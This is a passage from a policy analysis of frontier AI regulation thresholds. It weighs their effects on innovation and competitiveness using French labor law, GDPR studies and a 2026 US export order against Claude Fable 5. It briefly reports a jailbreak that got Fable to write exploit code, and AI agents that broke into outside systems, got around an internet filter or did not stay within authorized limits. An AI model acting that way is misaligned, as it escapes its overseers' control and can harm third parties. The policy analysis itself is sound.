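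The table overstates the benefit of combining compute and spending thresholds, because their errors are related. Compute costs money, so a small developer with very efficient methods is likely to fall below both thresholds. If both tests missed the same 20 dangerous models, a rule covering any model that met either threshold would still miss all 20. Lawmakers gain more from a second measure that fails for different reasons. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or the number of users, to catch the most widely used.

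The order of the tests matters too. Heim and Koessler would apply the compute threshold first and test only the models that exceed it, which saves money and gives developers early notice. But dangerous models below the threshold would never be tested. If 80 percent of dangerous models exceed the threshold and the capability test flags 90 percent of those, the system finds 72 percent. A better capability test could raise that figure to 80 percent at most.

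Officials could catch some of the models that the compute threshold misses by testing a sample of those below it, or by letting outside experts refer a model for testing, as the EU's scientific panel can. Either method might have drawn attention to a model like GPT-5, however much compute its training used. But both would remove some of the certainty that made compute attractive as a measure, since a developer below 10^26 could no longer be sure that the government would leave it alone. That uncertainty would be tolerable if a referral led only to a test at the government's expense. If it could lead directly to a pause, small developers would have reason to treat the published threshold as meaningless.

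## What earlier regulation did to innovation

The $20 million and $500 million costs in the decision rule's examples were assumptions, because frontier AI thresholds are too new for anyone to have measured their costs. But economists have studied how other laws affected innovation, including a French law with a numerical threshold much like those in the federal bills.

### French firms with 49 employees

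When a company in France reaches 50 employees, labor law requires it to create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many French firms stay just below 50, as the theory of notches predicts. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines whether these firms also innovate less.

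The study matched patents to the 1994 to 2007 tax records of 182,347 companies that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of companies with a patent rose steadily with size, dropped sharply just below 50 employees, then rose again more slowly. Because the drop could have causes other than regulation, the study also examined how exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew. On average, a 10 percent increase in market size raised patenting by about 1.1 percent two years later. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

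To estimate the loss for the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues treat the duties as a tax, τ, on the profits of every company above the threshold. Each successful innovation adds one product, and a company reaches 50 employees when it has n products. Compared with a company far below the threshold, innovation per product is multiplied by

(1 − τ × n)^(1/(η − 1)) just below the threshold, and by

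(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) above it,

where η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a company does more of it. The reduction is largest just below the threshold because adding one product brings the tax down on all n products at once. The estimated tax is 2.6 percent, n is about 14 and η is 1.5. A company just below the threshold therefore innovates only about 40 percent as intensively as it would without the law, and a company above it about 95 percent as intensively.

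Aghion and colleagues conclude that the law reduces total innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower France's annual growth rate from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. About four-fifths of the loss comes from existing companies innovating less at a given size, and about a tenth from fewer new companies. The total varies a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Estimated loss of innovation |
|---|---|
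| Main estimate | 5.7% |
| Research costs rise less steeply (η = 1.3) | 9.2% |
| Research costs rise more steeply (η = 2) | 2.9% |
| Middle half of simulations that allow for statistical error in the tax | 1.0% to 10.5% |
| Exporting manufacturers only | 15.2% |
| Companies can choose between minor and radical innovation | 5.3% |

The main estimate is even less certain than the table suggests. It depends on patents rising more slowly with company size above the threshold (a slope of 1.71) than below it (1.80), but the difference between the slopes is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11. On that comparison alone, the law might have no effect on companies above the threshold. The evidence that companies just below the threshold hold back is much stronger, since the same pattern appears in their response to foreign demand.

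The lost innovation seems to be mostly minor. Among the most-cited tenth of patents, the dip below 50 employees is barely visible. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured novelty from the text of patents, a measure only weakly correlated with citations. They suggest that a company about to take on the new duties wants an innovation big enough to justify them. However, few patents are in the top tenth, and the standard error of the estimated effect on them is about four times the estimate, which is too imprecise to conclude that thresholds never prevent a breakthrough. Aghion and colleagues also cite a comparison across countries by Griffith and Macartney, who found the reverse, with strict employment protection reducing radical innovation but not minor innovation.

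The study measures only the harms of the French law. Workers may gain from better protection and a greater say in how their company is run, but Aghion and colleagues leave weighing those gains against the lost patents to later research.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers any company, wherever based, that processes the personal data of people in the EU. Regulators can fine violators up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. For mobile apps, the law works like a very low threshold, because it applies to a student with one free app as well as to Google.

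*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but in the quarter when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 did. The store lost about a third of its apps within a year. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 30 to 60 percent).

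The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of about 3 percent, so consumers lost little. The apps that developers never launched matter more. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. The law seems to have prevented successful apps at nearly the same rate as unsuccessful ones. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, the new burden would mainly have discouraged the failures.

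Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps. That figure assumes that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. If developers can predict success even slightly, with a correlation of 0.12 between expected and actual quality, the loss falls to 17.5 percent. The smaller figure is probably better, because the researchers chose that correlation to match the observed fall in successful apps.

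All these estimates assume that GDPR caused the change, and the study has no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six other countries, including India and Japan, the figure was between 38 and 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues think that GDPR affected developers worldwide, but the numbers would be the same if the law had done very little and something else had removed apps everywhere.

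Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that other cause may have been Google's first large purge of outdated apps, which began at around the same time. The number of apps on Google's store fell by 116,654 in a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but dated them to well before or long after the law, and the Oxford researchers think they missed this purge.

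The criticism seriously weakens the finding that a third of apps left because of GDPR, but it weakens the finding about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues report that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers show that the law deterred some apps, but they are hardly enough to confirm that it halved the number of new ones. On the other hand, the survey missed developers who had already gone out of business.

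Janßen and colleagues tried to compare the loss with the law's benefit. The average app asked for 1.42 privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, before the law and 1.32 afterward. Using other researchers' estimates of what people will pay to avoid such requests, they value the improvement at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user a year. They put the loss from missing apps at $28.74, but say they lack confidence in the price estimate behind that figure. The comparison can't settle whether the law was worth having.

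### Venture capital after the same law

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a study of venture capital investment in young companies, makes a better comparison, between European ventures and those in the United States and the rest of the world. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) first reported the results in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a few months after the law took effect. The published version's data cover more than two years before the law and almost a year after it, according to INFORMS, which publishes the journal. European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money than the others. The effect was largest for companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. The overall effect was much smaller between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018, when companies had to obey it.

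Every account of this research reports that investment in EU technology firms fell after the GDPR, but the accounts differ on how much. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) reports 18 percent fewer deals and a drop of more than half in the amount invested. A press release from the research group DCI reports 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal, which together imply a 51 percent fall in total investment (0.739 × 0.662 is about 0.49). AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* puts the fall in investment at 36 percent. Someone arguing about AI regulation can therefore cite the same research for a loss of 18 percent, measured in deals, or 51 percent, measured in total investment.

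Comparing Europe with the United States can also exaggerate the damage. Suppose each had 100 deals a month and the law led investors to move ten deals from Europe to the United States. Europe would then have 90 deals and the United States 110. Europe would have lost 10 percent of its deals but would appear 18 percent worse off than the United States, and the total number of deals worldwide would not have changed.

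There is some evidence that investors redirected their money. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that they shifted toward ventures closer to home. They also relied more on joint deals, particularly those led by an EU investor, and this offset part of the decline. These findings might reassure an American official if the rule in question applies to everyone, or alarm them if it applies only to American companies. Venture capital pays for innovation but isn't a measure of it, since some of the missing deals would have funded companies that failed.

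### Rules that prompt innovation

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued the opposite, that well-designed environmental regulation can lead companies to innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying. Under this view, known as the Porter hypothesis, a factory that has to cut its emissions may discover that it was wasting fuel.

It matters whether innovation offsets all of a rule's cost or only part of it. Suppose a testing rule costs an AI developer $20 million, and the tests reveal faults whose repair is worth $8 million to the company. The rule has prompted innovation, but the developer is still $12 million worse off. If the repairs are worth $25 million, the rule pays for itself. A company has a reason to run tests that earn more than they cost even without a rule, but it might still not run them, because managers overlook things and a company may refuse to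 pay for a testing method that its competitors could copy for free.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief assumes that regulation slows innovation, but Abiri writes that "the opposite is quite often true". He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.

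The two sources Abiri cites for this claim in his introduction support something weaker. Porter and van der Linde's article argues that good regulation can have this effect, not that it often does. A 2017 review of research on environmental regulation by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded, in Abiri's summary, that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can induce innovation in cleaner technologies. That is good evidence against predictions that regulation will ruin industries. But a carmaker that moves engineers from gasoline engines to batteries may be inventing different things without inventing more. Abiri also notes that much of the research in this area deals with environmental regulation.

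His other examples have similar problems. The venture capital research contradicts the claim that investment flows toward regulated markets, at least for young European technology companies in the year after GDPR. Tesla's success doesn't show how much carmakers would have invented without emissions standards. Tesla also earned money by selling regulatory credits to competitors that missed their targets, and none of the federal AI bills described earlier would give safe developers anything similar to sell.

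Still, Abiri is right that many people assume a general conflict between regulation and innovation without much evidence. Even within labor law, the findings are mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found that innovation increased after American states restricted dismissals. A possible reason is that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten to fire them. But innovation also increased when Spain relaxed a labor rule that depended on company size. The effect evidently depends on what a rule requires and whom it covers, so an official who assumes that every AI threshold must slow innovation has no better evidence than Abiri does.

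### What carries over to frontier AI

The French law and GDPR applied to many thousands of companies, most of them small, while the Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule for AI to cover no more than fifteen companies. The estimate of missing apps is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a threshold of 10^26 operations, since a company that can spend $210 million on a training run is unlikely to abandon it because of paperwork. The estimate is more relevant to low thresholds, such as the 10^23 operations that President Biden's order set for biological models, because those cover developers who might give up.

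The app study also matters for companies that build products on other people's models, since they have to wait when a model they need is delayed. If nobody can predict which of their products will succeed, and a delay drives some of these companies out of business, society will lose good products as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues' evidence on unpredictability is still fairly strong even if Google's purge caused many of the disappearances, because it concerns new apps.

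The French estimate averages the behavior of thousands of companies, so the mistakes of individual managers largely cancel out. With only fifteen developers covered, one company's decision to stay below the threshold could account for the entire effect. An official would learn more from talking to the two or three developers planning training runs near 10^26 operations than from applying a French percentage to the whole industry.

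Because frontier developers are so large, some duties would cost them very little and others a great deal. For a company with $1 billion in annual profit, the French tax of 2.6 percent would come to $26 million a year. The Commerce Department's reporting proposal would have cost about $50,000 per company. A pause that cost the company one month's profit would take about $83 million, more than three times the French tax. The French study therefore gives no reason to expect that reporting alone would noticeably reduce innovation, but it doesn't show that pauses would be harmless.

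Whether the costs are fixed matters most for the French estimate. Aghion and colleagues' model treats the duties as a tax on each additional dollar of profit, so it predicts less innovation at every company above 50 employees. If an AI developer instead pays $20 million a year for an audit regardless of its size, the audit doesn't reduce the reward for further growth once the developer has crossed the threshold. The part of the 5.7 percent that comes from larger companies, which was also the least certain part of the estimate, would then have no equivalent in AI.

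The dip just below the threshold should still appear, because even a fixed cost gives a company a reason not to cross it. That incentive would mainly affect developers trying to catch up. A leading company planning a run of 10^27 operations won't scale it back by nine-tenths to avoid an audit, while a smaller competitor planning 1.1 × 10^26 might well stay under. A frontier threshold could therefore protect the leading companies from competition even if it barely changed their research. Janßen and colleagues cite studies suggesting that GDPR increased market concentration.

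Some AI duties are not fixed, however. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each new model, so a company could save money by releasing fewer models with larger changes. This resembles the French companies' apparent preference for radical innovation. Fewer, larger releases might do little harm to progress, but they could be bad for safety if testers and users had less chance to notice problems between models.

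Studies like these also cover only the first few years after a law takes effect. That is long enough to see whether apps ask for fewer permissions, but too short to see whether a law has prevented a rare catastrophe. Suppose that without a rule there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, and that the rule halves that chance. The rule then prevents an expected $500 million in damage a year. But even without it, the chance of a disaster in the first five years is only about 4.9 percent, so an economist who studied those years would probably find no disasters either way and would report the rule's costs but no benefit.

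The rarity of the harm also weakens the case for applying the Porter hypothesis to AI. A factory can measure its emissions every day and learn which changes reduce them, but a developer trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened can learn only from tests, which may not predict the real danger. Rules against common failures, such as models leaking customers' data, are more likely to prompt improvements that pay for themselves.

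The evidence about unclear rules applies more easily to AI. In Janßen and colleagues' survey, 36 percent of developers named not knowing the details of GDPR as a challenge. One had removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was so uncertain. Publishing a clear threshold would spare small companies and researchers that problem with almost no loss of safety, whichever estimate of the wider effect on innovation is right.

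## What AI restrictions already applied show about competitiveness

Privacy and labor laws provide only indirect evidence of how a frontier AI threshold would affect competitiveness. More direct evidence comes from June 2026, when a Commerce Department order took what was probably the strongest publicly available model out of use for almost three weeks.

### The order against Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company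 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable returned the next day, so the controls lasted 18 days and Fable was offline for 19.

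The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

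Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

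Asking a model a question and reading its answer probably does not count as receiving an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the same rules do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreign national as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

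Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to call the legal framework plausible, although he wrote before the letter became public. He also noted that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it. An official who plans to enforce a threshold through the same power should allow for a real chance of losing in court.

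### Customers and rivals after the shutdown

The most detailed figures on what customers did come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used them to argue that Anthropic lost business to GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The last column is the sum of the post's figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

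| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic's share of tokens | Z.ai's share | Five Chinese developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 (before Fable) | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| June 9–15 (launch and shutdown) | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

These figures hardly show a move from American to Chinese models. Z.ai gained, but the five Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly over the month, so much of Z.ai's gain probably came from the other four. Z.ai's gain was also smaller than it looks, because the post's daily figures show an older Z.ai model already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 percent of the total.

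Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points measured from the week it launched Fable, but only 1.5 points measured from the week before. Because total traffic on OpenRouter was growing quickly, Anthropic still processed about 23 percent more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before the launch. GLM-5.2 also cost about a tenth as much as Fable, so some developers might have tried it anyway, and there is no way to tell how many.

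Chinese models had taken most of OpenRouter's traffic long before the order. Gülen (2026) reported in February that their share had reached 61 percent. Fortune (2026) put the American share at roughly 70 percent a year earlier and 30 percent by August, and attributed the shift to price and performance.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see the launch of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. They date the launch to the day after the order, while *Quantitative Analysis* dates the announcement to June 16. Either way, Z.ai must have done most of the work before Commerce sent its letter. The order may still have helped Z.ai find customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls, and the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could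 help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported new concern about the reliability of American AI. The token counts for June won't show whether this concern led any foreign government to choose a Chinese model for its next system.

Anthropic's own sales recovered quickly. Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The payments company Ramp tracks what American businesses spend on AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at 43.8 percent in August. Ramp's figures leave out foreign businesses, which had the most reason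 to worry about another order.

Nobody has published an estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost, but a rough one is possible. In Fable's first month back on sale, it accounted for 11.4 percent of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models. At May's revenue, that share of 19 days' sales is about $280 million. The true loss was probably smaller at first, because many customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 instead, but it could prove larger if some never came back. The figure also excludes customers' own losses. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies with Fable built into their products might face interruptions and would have to find and reroute every system that used it. Still, $280 million is roughly in line with the $500 million assumed earlier as the cost of pausing a harmless model.

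The order does not seem to have deterred investors either. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the order barely changed its central forecast, and Anthropic priced its public offering on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. But the company told investors that similar government actions could happen again and seriously damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

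The shutdown also had a lasting effect on the product. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which makes Fable slightly less useful in daily work, though nobody has measured by how much.

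### Licensing without criteria

Most of the criticism was about procedure. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing of frontier models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, said the Fable order was the preclearance that the president had disclaimed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and used export controls when the company didn't.

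Recorded Future's *The Shift* objected that the government never pointed to a clear threshold that made Fable riskier than comparable models. The restriction was so under-specified that a developer that wanted to comply in advance could not have known what to change, and a rival with a similar model could not have known whether it would be restricted next. The government soon asked one such rival, OpenAI, to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied and launched the model in July. According to Hammond, the company's annualized revenue rose by 35 percent in the first half of the quarter.

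Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticized the government for being caught by surprise and improvising with powers designed for other purposes, without giving the company due process. He took no position on whether the order was wise. Rozenshtein also called for Congress to write a framework with proper standards. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much more they let a user do than existing tools allow. By that measure, the Amazon jailbreak would score low if Anthropic's tests are right and high if Sacks is right, so officials and the company would at least have had a specific question to settle.

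Graylin and Rosenwasser overstated the damage when they wrote that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers at American laboratories out of their own models. They reasoned that up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful permanent residents, whom the order exempted. Rozenshtein made the sounder point that the order could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order stopped sales of a finished model for 19 days but let Anthropic keep developing new ones, so it provides little evidence about how stopping development would affect the American lead.

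### Rules with little or no record

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited the number of advanced chips that companies could export to most countries. It also added the unpublished weights of some AI models to the export control list. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation". Nobody can check that claim, because the main requirements never took effect.

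The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule may have made the later trouble with Fable worse. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce could in principle have put the models in a listed export category, but that the category for model weights had disappeared with the rule. A listed category would have given developers some warning, though it might not have covered ordinary users, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

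In the European Union, developers of new general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess the risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Regulators have been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. No one has published measurements of what the duties cost, how many releases they delayed or whether they led any developer to relocate, and four months of enforcement would be too short to tell. The duties evidently did not stop Anthropic from launching Fable worldwide in June 2026. Europeans lost access because of the American order, which angered them, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations.

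Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Europe's lack of frontier AI companies, together with its shortage of venture capital, as a sign of the risks of over-regulation. The duties on general-purpose models can't have caused that lack, because the American companies were far ahead before the duties began. Older European laws might have contributed, but the investment studies described earlier cover only the first year or so of one of them.

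The state laws have even less of a record. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Bullock describes California's law as light-touch and notes that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones account of how it manages risk. If a short, general document is enough, compliance must cost a frontier developer almost nothing, though it may not improve safety much either. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, launched Fable five months after the law took effect, so the law did not seriously hinder at least one major release.

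Illinois's law could cost more because it requires audits, but the audits had not begun when Bullock wrote in July. He expects the law's vague standards to encourage auditors to compete for customers by being lenient, since the companies they audit choose and pay them. Nobody has measured compliance costs or relocations for any of the three laws. Developers would probably gain little by moving to another state, since Illinois's law also covers companies based elsewhere.

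China provides a longer record of review before release. By the end of 2025, more than 700 generative AI models had gone through the security assessment and filing that China requires of public services, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They conclude that such review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. This is fair evidence that review need not halt AI development, but it doesn't show whether Chinese developers would have moved faster without it. The reviews also enforce political controls on content, so the burden they place on developers would be a poor guide to the burden of testing for hacking ability.

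### Voluntary pauses in 2026

Two American developers stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). It still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

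OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter. It announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

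Neither company has published what its pauses cost, and their revenue is only a weak clue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing Anthropic made before going public, thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months. The commentary calls this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and says the company struggled relative to OpenAI, but attributes this mainly to the quality of the two companies' models. Although the August pauses did not stop either company from growing, that quarter's sales came mostly from models trained earlier, so any loss from delayed training would show up in later quarters.

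The pauses were also voluntary, so they are limited evidence of what a government order would do. A company choosing to pause can stop the training it values least, keep selling everything else and resume when a competitor gets too close. A mandatory pause of the same length would probably hurt it more. However, both companies paused after embarrassing incidents, when carrying on as before would also have hurt them.

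### How researchers measure the lead

Researchers measure a lead in months by comparing the dates on which two groups of models first reached the same test score. If an American model first scored 150 in January and a Chinese model first did so in May, the American lead at that score was four months. Epoch AI has used this method with its general capabilities index and puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

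Such figures compare closed models with open ones, but commentators often treat them as the American lead over China, because the strongest closed models are American and most of the strongest open ones are Chinese. American companies also release open models, however, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. If a closed Chinese model were better than any open one, the gap would overstate the American lead.

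Release dates can overstate or understate a country's lead. OpenAI finished enough of GPT-6.1 Astra to test it and then shelved it, so public comparisons leave it out. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models. Test scores can mislead too, because a model distilled from a stronger one may match it on familiar benchmarks but do worse on new problems. The British figure covers one dangerous skill, so it is more useful for judging the risk from open models than for judging who leads in medicine or engineering.

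Small errors matter when a lead is this short. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month gap equals about five points. An error of two points would change the estimated lead by more than a month and a half.

### How a pause changes the lead

Suppose the United States stops its own developers for d months while foreign rivals keep working. If s is the share of the rivals' progress that depends on copying American models, that part of their progress stops too, and the lead shrinks by

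d × (1 − s).

If half of rivals' progress depends on copying, a two-month pause shortens a four-month lead to three months. The table uses the same four-month lead with other assumptions.

| Length of pause | No progress from copying (s = 0) | Half from copying (s = 0.5) | Most from copying (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 3.4 months ahead | 3.7 months ahead | 3.9 months ahead |
| 2 months | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 3.6 months ahead |
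| 6 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 2.8 months ahead |

Nobody has measured s. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models, which suggests that s is above zero. The formula probably understates the loss from short pauses. A rival four months behind still has four months of American progress left to copy when the pause begins, so copying may hardly slow in the first two months. In that case the loss would be closer to the figures in the first column.

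A pause would usually shorten the American lead by less than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that American progress stops completely, whereas a developer waiting for permission to release one model can usually go on training the next. R Street reports that President Trump scrapped a planned 90-day review of frontier models after industry leaders argued that it would slow the United States relative to China, and that the final order allowed 30 days. The extra 60 days would shorten the lead by a month if development stopped during a review and s was 0.5. If development continued, the lead would shrink by far less, although the developer would still lose two months of sales.

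The result also depends on how many developers have to stop. If the leading American laboratory is one month ahead of the second, stopping only the leader for two months sets the country back by at most one month, because the second laboratory overtakes it during the pause. An order against a single company may therefore be disastrous for that company without changing the national lead much.

If rivals also stop for r months, the loss falls to (d − r) × (1 − s). If they stop for one month of a two-month pause and s is 0.5, the United States loses half a month.

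### The competitiveness debate

The Trump administration, R Street and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, all worry that regulation will let China catch up. A short lead makes this worry more reasonable. If the United States is only four months ahead and rivals copy little, a four-month pause would eliminate the lead. Safety could also suffer if customers switched to Chinese open-weight models, which no American regulator can recall. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. That warning is weak evidence, though, since companies going public list every risk they can think of and seldom estimate how likely each one is.

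The competitiveness argument is strong against long development pauses that apply only to American companies, but much weaker against reporting duties, which do not halt any company's frontier work. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own record. R Street quotes officials as calling AI "too important to smother in bureaucracy", yet those officials ordered the longest known government interruption of an American frontier model.

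Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the company employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development want a coordinated slowdown. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to competitors, so they all keep racing even if they would prefer more time to make their models safe. If they all slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and, finally, global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. As thezvi reads its filing, the company will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

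Coordination among American companies solves only the domestic half of this problem. It would keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the same position relative to each other while both lost ground to Z.ai. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Amodei used to argue that American laboratories could not slow down because China would not. They think this argument no longer holds, since China has reviewed models before release for years. But checking a finished chatbot is very different from agreeing to train new models more slowly. Until somebody can verify that foreign developers have slowed down, r in the formula might be zero.

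Graylin and Rosenwasser's stronger argument is that the length of the lead matters less than people suppose. They compare AI to electricity and expect national success to depend on how widely and safely industry uses it. Spending data partly support this view. Businesses spent only about a ninth of their Anthropic budgets on Fable, and Hammond quotes an investor in the company who says most people don't need the most advanced models. If ordinary firms get most of their benefit from older and cheaper models, a few weeks' delay at the frontier costs the economy little, but an interruption that made foreign customers distrust every American model could cost much more.

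This view is less persuasive on national security. A military or intelligence agency trying to break into a well-defended network may need the best model available, and using a slightly worse one widely would not make up for lacking it. Having the best model would also matter more if AI took over much of AI research, because a small lead could then grow by itself. An official's estimate of the harm from losing a month therefore depends a good deal on which of these uses they have in mind.

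People who emphasize adoption still disagree about what the government should do. R Street responded to the order against Fable by warning against preclearance. War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy outlet, argued that unpredictable pauses push users toward Chinese models, and concluded that the United States needs the kind of mandatory review body that President Trump's order avoided. Customers could probably plan around either arrangement more easily than around private letters. But the two differ greatly on safety, because without a review body the government would have no regular way to stop a model that really was dangerous.

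## What thresholds do to academic and independent safety research

When the Commerce Department's order took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June, outside researchers and Anthropic's customers both lost access to the model. An interruption that short probably delays a paper rather than preventing it. A statutory threshold could keep outsiders away from the strongest models for years, but it could also make developers disclose information that outsiders have never been able to see.

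### How a threshold can hinder research

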